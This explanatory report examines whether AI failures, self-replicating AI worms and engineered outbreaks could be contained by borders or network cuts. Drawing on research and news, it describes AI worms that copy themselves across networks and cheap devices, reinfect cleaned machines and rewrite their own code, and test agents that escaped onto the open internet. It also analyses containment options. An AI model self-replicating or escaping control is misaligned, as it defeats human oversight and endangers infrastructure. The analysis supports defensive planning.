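Automatic repair can also cause outages by spreading a faulty fix. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers because it went out quickly and nobody checked it first. If the company had sent it to 1 percent of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. But when attackers are already using a flaw, waiting leaves the other 99 percent exposed. AI that could test a fix thoroughly within minutes would shorten that exposure, provided it didn't miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the fix.

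### When institutions use the same few models

Software can also cause trouble everywhere while running normally. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this mathematically in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

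Suppose ten hospitals each rely on their own doctors, who independently misjudge 5 percent of cases of a new disease. The chance that all ten hospitals misjudge the same kind of case is about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten switch to one AI model that errs 1 percent of the time, they make far fewer mistakes, but the chance that all ten fail together rises to 1 in 100. Real doctors share textbooks and blind spots, so their failures are never fully independent, but doctors are less alike than copies of one program.

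In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish this single-model risk from a multi-model risk, in which different models fail together because they have similar designs or training data. Variety among suppliers protects well against the first risk, but how much it helps with the second depends on how similar the suppliers' models are.

Different large language models make fairly similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set of questions with 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Errors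 were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly selected language model to choose, around 20 percent got none. Not all of that gap is error, because employers who agree on who is unqualified would also turn down the same people.

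Forecasting gives a more direct measure of how much independent judgement several models add. If n forecasters' errors all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is about as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three together are worth about 1.2. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are worth about 2 or more.

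Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus. But these were skilled forecasters who did much better than the models, and the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

Programs that AI writes have a similar weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. For example, if each program were right 90 percent of the time and failures were independent, the majority would be right 99.1 percent of the time. Half of that improvement would bring the majority to only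 about 94.6 percent.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges how researchers measure similarity between models. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of it reversed. They don't conclude that the models are independent, however. If all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the adjustment will wrongly attribute the shared failures to difficulty.

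Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer models and corrected for how popular each wrong answer was among the other models. Some shared error remained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared error was about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Using a variety of models therefore seems to reduce shared errors, but a buyer can't tell how different models are from their suppliers' names. National AI systems would protect countries from each other's errors only if those systems failed on different cases.

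For containment, the effect of a shared error matters more than its cause. Ten banks that misread the same market will all sell at once, whether the market was hard to read or their models had the same training. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because switching models won't help with a question that no model can answer. Most of the measurements come from exam questions, so they show that models make similar errors, but not that institutions would act on those errors before somebody noticed.

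### What would make an outage last

The failures that have spread furthest have done limited damage. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers on every inhabited continent, but most were working again within a week, and Amazon's cloud customers were back online within a day. Hospitals and airlines had many delays and lost a lot of money, but none of these failures was close to a catastrophe. People knew what had broken, the equipment was intact, and nothing kept breaking the systems after they were fixed. An AI-caused outage would be much worse if it removed those advantages.

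Destroyed equipment takes far longer to replace than software. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to repeatedly connect a large diesel generator to the grid out of step until it shook apart. An attacker who did the same to many generators or transformers would cause damage that a software update could not repair. American buyers of large transformers were already waiting more than two years for delivery in 2025.

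In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain. The loss was regional. Service failed mainly for banks, delivery companies and other customers that ran their systems from those sites. Amazon's data centres elsewhere kept working and had spare capacity, and the company advised customers to move there.

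Puerto Rico gives an idea of how bad a long outage can be even with outside help. Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath had caused 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018. Crews and equipment came from the mainland United States. If an attack had wrecked grids on several continents in the same week, those crews would have been busy at home, and every country would have been bidding for the same transformers.

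Repair also slows when the crews need the network that has failed. In October 2021 a mistake disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet and cut off the tools its engineers would have used to correct it. They had to go to the buildings in person, and the outage lasted about six hours. A blackout can slow repair across a whole country in the same way, because telephone masts can run out of battery power while engineers are still coordinating a restart. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence between power and communications. After the Iberian blackout, Kaschnitz recommended guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours and testing more often whether plants can start without outside power.

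When automatic systems fail, the last resort is to operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015, Russian hackers took over operators' computers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on manually within about six hours. This was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them.

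AI could erode that skill, even among experienced people. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the drop. If grid operators lost skill in the same way, an AI failure that Ukraine's engineers would have repaired in an afternoon could take much longer to fix in every country that had automated the same job.

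## Could AI that copies itself be confined to one network or country?

After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians could fix one computer and move on to the next, because nothing would break the first one again. Self-replicating AI, which can copy itself to new machines and run there without human help, could reinfect a computer that had been fixed. It would spread from machine to machine, as NotPetya did. But NotPetya had a fixed set of techniques, while an AI system could look for a different weakness in each machine.

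### What a new copy needs

To copy itself, an AI system must reach and enter a machine with enough memory and processing power, put a complete copy of the model there, and keep it running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 86 tasks to test these abilities. The five leading models they tested in 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the separate parts.

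National borders don't remove any of these conditions. A request from Canada reaches a server in Brazil in a fraction of a second, and most countries don't inspect it on the way. In tests in May 2026 by Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, AI agents copied themselves across national borders, according to the website Live in the Future. The best success rate had risen from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, and each target ran a program with a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed.

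A model's size is a bigger obstacle to copying than distance. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 4.5 gigabytes in a common compressed form. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second can send it anywhere in the world in half an hour. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Sending one of those over the same connection would take more than 11 days, and hardly any computer outside a data centre could run it.

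### A worm among 33 vulnerable machines

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a computer worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They tested it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help after launch. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network.

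The worm used an ordinary open-weight language model from 2025 that fits on a single powerful graphics processor. Infected machines too weak to run the model sent their prompts to infected machines that could. The worm also used published descriptions to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Organisations that take months to install a fix would therefore be exposed even if the model were old.

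Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none ran software that would have detected and blocked an intruder. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many strong ones, or avoid active monitoring. They also gave it no tools for hiding, which a criminal would probably add. The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half. It would spread more slowly where weak machines are rarer.

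The researchers still had to keep the worm inside the test network. It rewrote its own code several times after failed attacks, so they could not trust any protection inside a machine it might control. Instead, they put the barriers on the underlying host computers, which the worm could not access, and blocked outgoing traffic by default. A power company could protect its control systems in a similar way. An ordinary office would find it harder because its staff need to exchange data with the outside world all day.

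### Small models on cheap devices

Most homes have no powerful graphics processor, but many have a television box or another smart device. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for the AI company Anthropic whether such devices could run an AI model. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, writing a 300-word page takes about 17 minutes.

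Another test measured whether a model could set up a working AI model on unfamiliar equipment. A model with only 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their setup success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

The full sequence was harder. Zhou and Freeman's team simulated eight Android devices and placed a worm on one. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The team found that stronger models could also complete its simplified tests, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

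Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, letting the worm enter the simulated devices without a password. Saxton quotes the study's admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed".

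Kurtzer is right that no small model completed the sequence. But missing passwords are common on cheap devices. In January 2026 the security company Synthient estimated that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that doesn't depend on AI, had grown to more than 2 million devices. Many were unofficial Android television boxes with no password protection. The test conditions were therefore fairly realistic for cheap home devices, though not for a well-run company.

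### What responders can do with a few days

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubles every three days, one infected device becomes about 1,000 after 30 days and about a million after 60. If responders notice the infection at 1,000 devices and need two weeks to act, about 25,000 devices will be infected by the time they do.

If the AI replicated slowly, a barrier that blocks 99 percent of attempts to cross a border would delay the spread by about 20 days. Human officials could then take part in the response if somebody noticed the AI in time, but slow growth may also make it harder to notice.

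Growth continues only if new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. Doubling every three days without losses means that each copy makes about 0.23 new ones a day. If a copy survives for an average of L days, its reproduction number is

R = 0.23 × L

Defenders can reduce R by removing copies sooner or by securing devices that the AI could otherwise infect. If they secure a fraction of those devices, chosen at random, R falls by about the same fraction. The table shows how many they would have to secure to bring R down to 1.

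| Average time before removal | R | Vulnerable devices to secure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.7 | None |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 57% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 86% |
| 1 year | 84 | 99% |

A company with a security team might find an infected server within days, while the owner of a television box may not look for an infection if it still plays films. The AI system could therefore persist in homes after it has died out in offices. Cleaning a device without fixing the security gap that let the AI in also does little good, since another copy can infect it again. Guan and colleagues built their worm so that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned devices.

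Even if defences fail, growth slows as suitable devices run out. Mirai, a worm without AI that attacked cameras and home routers in 2016, infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, according to a 2017 analysis by Manos Antonakakis and colleagues. Self-replicating AI would have fewer suitable devices if it needed a lot of memory, but more if it could work out how to break into devices its makers had never seen.

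Defenders can use AI too. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their system to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers programs that would find and delete a rogue AI. These programs would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal. However, a program with enough freedom to succeed might itself escape human control, and strict limits might make it fail. Software that only repairs known flaws avoids most of this problem but can't remove copies that are already running.

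### A model that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off. The maker of an open-weight model can delete the download page, but not the copies on other people's disks. It also can't refuse a dangerous request or limit how often somebody uses the model, because none of the requests pass through its servers.

The spread of an open-weight model is therefore permanent for practical purposes. Even if defenders removed every running copy of a worm, someone with the files saved on a disk could start it again. Smallpox, by contrast, no longer circulates, and the only known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, where governments can guard them. Nobody could guard every copy of a popular model, and a ban in one country would not affect copies in other countries.

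A released model can also become more dangerous over time. Earlier assessments had judged models that fit on one graphics processor too weak for this kind of attack. Guan and colleagues took such a model and, without retraining it, added software that gave it technical information, tracked what it had tried and divided the work into smaller steps. The model's developer could hardly have measured in 2025 what it could do with software that other people wrote a year later.

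Running copies still disappear if R stays below 1. An old model that survives also matters little if defences improve faster than the software around it.

### Here to stay, or easy to keep small?

Anthropic wants people to make devices harder for self-copying AI models to infect and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026)). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. In several incidents that year, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and acted on real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

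Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, thinks an AI system might not need to steal computers because it could rent them from a cloud company. Its original developer could then no longer turn it off. In that case, cloud companies could be a barrier if they know who their customers are and what they are running.

Others blame the incidents on carelessness. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says the agents did what their training had rewarded and that security around the tests was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, also sees negligence in OpenAI's case rather than an extremely capable AI going rogue. Some experts consider a takeover of the whole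 internet far-fetched because the internet is so divided.

Whether the agents had goals of their own makes little difference to how far a worm could spread, since Mirai spread widely without any. The sceptics' better argument is that ordinary security would have prevented the incidents. It would probably also stop much of the spread in well-run networks. But a worm needs only enough neglected devices to keep R above 1, and there are millions of them. A small, lasting population of self-replicating AI therefore seems plausible once small models can complete all the steps, but controlling most of the internet would require getting past much better defences.

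A permanent infection is not necessarily a catastrophe. Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later but by then did little harm. According to ABC News, Amodei warned that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage, which is about the scale of NotPetya. Mass deaths would require more, such as long power or water failures, which none of these experiments tested.

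Infected machines can also do harm far away, so a country could secure nearly all its own devices and still be attacked through devices elsewhere. Antonakakis and colleagues found that Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about 40 percent of the devices infected with the Mirai malware. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn was an American company that helped computers find websites, and the attack made Twitter, Netflix and other services hard to reach, mainly in the United States and Europe.

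### Disconnecting one country

A government could try to keep self-replicating AI out by cutting its country's connections to the rest of the internet. Vermeer thinks the United States might be able to isolate itself if it could make all the large US-based network operators stop exchanging routes with foreign networks at once. Private links and satellites would make complete separation harder.

The timing of disconnection matters even more. Disconnecting before the AI enters the country might keep it out for as long as the separation lasts. If 500 copies are already inside, though, they can keep multiplying on the domestic network. Disconnection would stop them from coordinating with copies abroad, but the government would still have to find them.

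Egypt disconnected almost completely from the internet for five days in 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million. Egypt's economy depended much less on the internet then than most economies do today. In 2016 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that an internet shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that is roughly $800 million a day, or $16 billion for 20 days.

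Cutting only the foreign connections would leave domestic services running and might cost less. But Deloitte's figure predates much of the move to cloud computing, and it leaves out losses abroad. Many foreign companies depend on data centres in Virginia, as Amazon's 2025 outage showed, so isolating the United States would also cause losses in countries the AI had not reached. A 20-day delay would hardly be worth this cost against a worm that threatened another NotPetya, but it might be against an attack on power and water systems, if engineers could use the time to protect them.

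Smaller disconnections are usually a better choice when responders know where the copies are. They can cut off one company's network, or the power to one data centre, and leave everyone else online. This works poorly when the copies are spread across a million television boxes in a hundred countries.

### Shutting down the internet worldwide

Vermeer also examines whether the United States could shut down the whole internet at short notice, and finds every method unreliable. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all 12 switched it off, most attempts to look up an address would probably fail after about a day, but an AI system that had stored the addresses could carry on.

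Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough but even less practical. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by other routes, including private cables and satellites. A highly capable AI might also be better than people at finding these routes.

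A shutdown would contain the AI without deleting it. People would still have to remove the copies, coordinating the work without the internet while payment systems, emergency services and technical support were failing. Any copies they missed could start spreading again when the internet came back. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being but doesn't estimate the size of either. A shutdown lasting weeks could itself become a global catastrophe, because it would disrupt food deliveries and hospitals in countries with no infected machines.

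Vermeer's most extreme option is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of an attack and retaliate. Many data centres might survive, since their buildings would shield the equipment inside.

Vermeer favours prevention and agreements between countries before a crisis, because no single country can reliably stop an AI that has already spread worldwide. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that planning for the period after an escape has received less attention than prevention, and proposes a framework for containing and disabling such an AI while keeping essential services running.

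*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American security officials during a massive cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was responsible. About a week later in the game, investigators traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted backup systems for essential infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines, all prepared in advance.

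Participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. If the United States wrongly blamed China and retaliated, it could start a war with China when it needed Chinese network operators to help stop the AI.

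## Could borders hold back an engineered outbreak?

A disease that spreads between people usually needs an infected traveller to carry it across a border, whereas a copied program can cross in a fraction of a second. Officials at airports, ports and checkpoints can test travellers, quarantine them or turn them back. How well this works depends mostly on how many people catch the disease before anyone notices it, and on whether they look ill. There is no public evidence that AI has contributed to an outbreak, so the best evidence about borders comes from natural diseases.

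### When isolating the sick is enough

Isolating people when they fall ill can't prevent infections they caused before they had symptoms. Suppose a share s of all infections comes from people without symptoms, and isolation prevents a share e of the rest. The reproduction number then falls from R to

R × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − e))

Even with perfect isolation of the sick, each case would still infect R × s others, where s is the share of spread that is silent. If R is 2.5, isolation alone fails whenever s is above 40 percent. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the silent share tends to grow during an outbreak, because people get better at isolating the sick.

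The table applies the formula to three diseases, assuming that isolation prevents 80 percent of the infections that come after symptoms begin.

| Outbreak | Known cases | R without control | Silent spread | R with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | About 8,100 | 3 | At most about 10% | 0.8 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2013–2016 | About 28,650 | 1.8 | Almost none | 0.4 |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Over 770 million | 2.6 | 48% | 1.5 |

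*The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) gives the R for COVID-19. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* gives the 48 percent figure, with a range of 38 to 53 percent. That figure counts only people who later fell ill, and people who never had symptoms made isolation even less effective.

People with SARS generally fell ill before they became infectious, while many people with COVID-19 became infectious first. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that this difference may explain why SARS was so much easier to control.

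Contact tracers can reduce silent spread by finding the people a patient met and quarantining them before they infect anyone. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* credits tracing and quarantine with success against smallpox and SARS. But tracers have to find contacts faster than the disease spreads. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a model in which tracing and isolation stopped an outbreak with R above 2.5 if less than 1 percent of the spread came before symptoms.

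The time available for tracing depends on the generation time, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. It is about 15 days for Ebola, and Chinazzi and colleagues used 7.5 days for COVID-19. If tracers need a week to reach a patient's contacts, that is about half a generation for Ebola and almost a whole one for COVID-19.

### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

SARS began in southern China in late 2002, and air travellers carried it to 29 countries and territories. There was no vaccine or proven drug, but hospitals isolated patients and protected their staff, health officials quarantined contacts, and the World Health Organization declared the outbreak contained in July 2003. Still, 84 percent of the 774 deaths were in mainland China and Hong Kong, the region where the outbreak started. In 2004 SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people,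 and officials contained it again.

To stop an Ebola outbreak in which each patient infects an average of 1.8 others, health workers have to prevent about 45 percent of infections. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone could not do that for many months. Nobody identified the disease for about three months, there were few treatment beds, and relatives caught it while washing the dead. More than 11,300 people died, but only 36 of the known cases were outside those three countries.

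Nigeria had 20 of the 36 Ebola cases recorded outside Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. An infected traveller flew into Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, in July 2014. Nigerian health workers traced nearly 900 contacts and made about 18,500 visits to check on them, and Nigeria's outbreak was over within three months.

COVID-19 had already spread widely when the Chinese government closed Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that by the previous day about 118,000 people in the city and 7,500 elsewhere in mainland China had caught it, and that doctors were detecting only about one infection in four. China then stopped nearly all transmission at home with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, which showed that even a disease spreading largely undetected could be controlled. But by then it was spreading in other countries. By June 2024 the pandemic had caused about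 27 million more deaths than normal worldwide.

### What the closure of Wuhan achieved

Chinazzi and colleagues simulated the pandemic with airline and commuter data for about 200 countries and territories. They estimated that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only 3 to 5 days. The closure did more for other countries, cutting cases exported from mainland China by 77 percent in early February. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* reached a similar figure with a simpler method. It compared the 95 cases that other countries reported between 28 January and 6 February with the 321 expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 70 percent.

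Exported cases picked up again after two or three weeks because other Chinese cities had their own outbreaks. Before the closure, about 86 percent of exported cases came from Wuhan. Afterwards, the largest source was Shanghai, with 28 percent.

Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated restrictions on travel between mainland China and other countries, with and without measures that reduced transmission. The table shows how many infected travellers from China other countries would detect each day by 1 March.

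| Cut in travel | Same transmission | Transmission down 25% | Transmission down 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 | 26 | Under 10 |
| 90% | 35 | 5 | Under 10 |

Reducing transmission by a quarter helped slightly more than cutting travel by 90 percent instead of 40 percent, and probably at much lower cost to trade. Without lower transmission, the 90 percent cut delayed the epidemic by at most two weeks. The delay formula for partial barriers gives 14 days for the same cut, using the 4.2-day doubling time that Chinazzi and colleagues estimated.

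Results for influenza are similar. *Lessons from past pandemics* cites a model of the 2009 pandemic in Hong Kong, in which a 99 percent cut in air travel from infected regions would have delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Also restricting land travel from mainland China would have extended the delay to about three and a half weeks, but neither measure would have made the epidemic much smaller. Screening is weaker still. In models, checks on departing and arriving passengers would catch only 34 to 54 percent of infected travellers.

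The closure of Wuhan also came late. According to *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread*, the first infected traveller most likely left China on 31 December 2019, 23 days before the closure and the same day that Wuhan's health authority announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. *Effect of Travel Restrictions of Wuhan City Against COVID-19* estimates that waiting another three days would have raised the risk of spread from the city by about 40 percent, and waiting another week by about 65 percent.

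### Islands that waited for a vaccine

A two-week delay helps little if nothing changes in the meantime, but some islands kept COVID-19 out until a vaccine was available. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared excess deaths (those above the number predicted from earlier trends) in 193 countries and territories during 2020 and 2021, adjusting for the age of their populations.

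| Group | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 145 places that are not islands | 194.3 |
| 48 islands | 64.8 |
| Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan | −2.1 |

The five places in the last row openly aimed to keep the virus out or eliminate it. China is not an island, so geography can't fully explain their success. Mongolia, which has long land borders with Russia and China, also had fewer deaths than expected. It banned most arrivals for 406 days.

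Among islands that closed their borders completely at some point, those that stayed closed longer had clearly fewer excess deaths. Elsewhere the relationship was weak. One likely reason is that an island can stop passenger flights and ferries and still unload cargo, whereas a country with busy land borders has to deal with lorry drivers, commuters and informal crossings.

Good government may explain part of the benefit. When Boyd and colleagues took corruption into account, using the 19 islands with suitable data, the link between longer closures and fewer deaths was no longer statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule the link out. Iceland and Barbados never closed completely, relying instead on quarantine and other checks, and they also had fewer deaths than expected. The study found no consistent relationship between border closures and economic growth, although closures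 must have hurt islands that depended on tourism.

The number of deaths after a border reopens depends on how well people are protected by then. New Zealand began reopening its border in February 2022, when most adults had received a vaccine, and its total excess deaths since the start of the pandemic stayed below zero until April 2023. China dropped its controls in December 2022, when many of its oldest people had not received enough doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated that China had about 1.9 million excess deaths in the next two months.

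### Ships and influenza in 1918

Islands could gain from delay even when no vaccine was coming. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on ships and kept the disease out. Neighbouring Western Samoa did not, and lost 19 to 22 percent of its people, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) examined 11 Pacific jurisdictions. The four that apparently used quarantine to delay or exclude the disease all had lower excess death rates than those that did not use it.

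Australia was one of the four. In October 1918 it began holding ships on which anyone had fallen ill during the voyage. It also held all ships from New Zealand and South Africa for seven days, even if nobody on board was sick, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. Staff took the temperature of everyone in quarantine at least once a day. Long voyages helped, since an outbreak on board had often ended before the ship arrived. *Public Health in a Federation* explains that the main danger came from ships bringing soldiers home from Europe.

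Influenza reached Australia around the end of the year, after the worst of the pandemic had passed. About 3 in every 1,000 Australians died, compared with about 8 in every 1,000 New Zealanders. Most other countries that tried to quarantine ships failed. *Back to the Future* attributes these failures to quarantines that began after the virus had arrived, or that let in people who were infected but not yet ill.

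COVID-19 showed that Pacific island governments could still close their borders to an outbreak by cancelling flights. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* had been too pessimistic in concluding that by 2009 air travel had made timely quarantine unrealistic for most Pacific islands. Half of the 12 Pacific island countries that Boyd and colleagues group as Oceania kept their borders completely closed for at least 768 days. The 12 countries averaged 34 excess deaths per 100,000 people, about a fifth of the average for all 193 places in their study.

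### What an attacker could change

A natural outbreak usually starts in one place. An attacker could release a disease in cities in several countries at once, and closing the borders between them would then do little good. Each country would have to control an outbreak that was already inside. If ten countries each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 35 percent. They would also compete for the same tests, masks and specialists, so they could not help one another as much as other countries helped West Africa during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. An attacker who was never caught could also strike again after the first outbreak was over.

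Border controls would be least effective against a disease that spreads unnoticed for a long time. HIV is the clearest natural example. It probably began spreading among people in Kinshasa in the early twentieth century, but infected people often feel well for years, and doctors first described AIDS in 1981. By then HIV was on several continents. The United States barred visitors with HIV from 1987 to 2010, but many Americans already had the virus and were passing it to one another. HIV spreads slowly, but it spread for decades before anyone was looking for it, and it has killed more than 40 million people.

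Smallpox was deadly and spread quite easily between people, but patients had a distinctive rash and were rarely infectious before they felt ill. In 1972 a pilgrim brought it back to Yugoslavia, where doctors had not seen a case for more than 40 years and took about a month to recognise it. The government then quarantined contacts, restricted travel and vaccinated about 18 million people. The outbreak ended within two months of its discovery, after 175 cases and 35 deaths.

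Whether borders can help therefore depends on when symptoms appear as well as how fast the disease spreads. Any barrier gives a shorter delay when cases double quickly, but officials know whom to stop if people become visibly ill before they can infect others. A barrier would delay a slow disease for longer, but if the disease spread without symptoms, officials would not know that they needed one.

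Resistance to existing drugs would make a disease deadlier without necessarily making it harder to contain. Health workers stopped SARS with isolation and quarantine, which don't depend on drugs. Resistance would matter more for containment where a drug also prevents spread, as when doctors give it to patients' contacts. A disease that evaded existing vaccines would be worse, since Yugoslavia could not have protected 18 million people from smallpox in 1972 without a vaccine.

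### How much AI helps attackers

Many plans to engineer an outbreak would fail because making a disease agent takes laboratory skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes up for missing skill. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

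About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other participants, but the AI group got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

AI helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. The two results are consistent if practical skill is the main obstacle. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that they believe it often is for untrained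 people.

Other researchers doubt that this obstacle will protect anyone for long. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the AI conversations from Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial. It finds that the models often gave wrong advice, even on steps that needed no laboratory skill, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial is good evidence about the models it tested, but it probably understates what a beginner could do with a current one.

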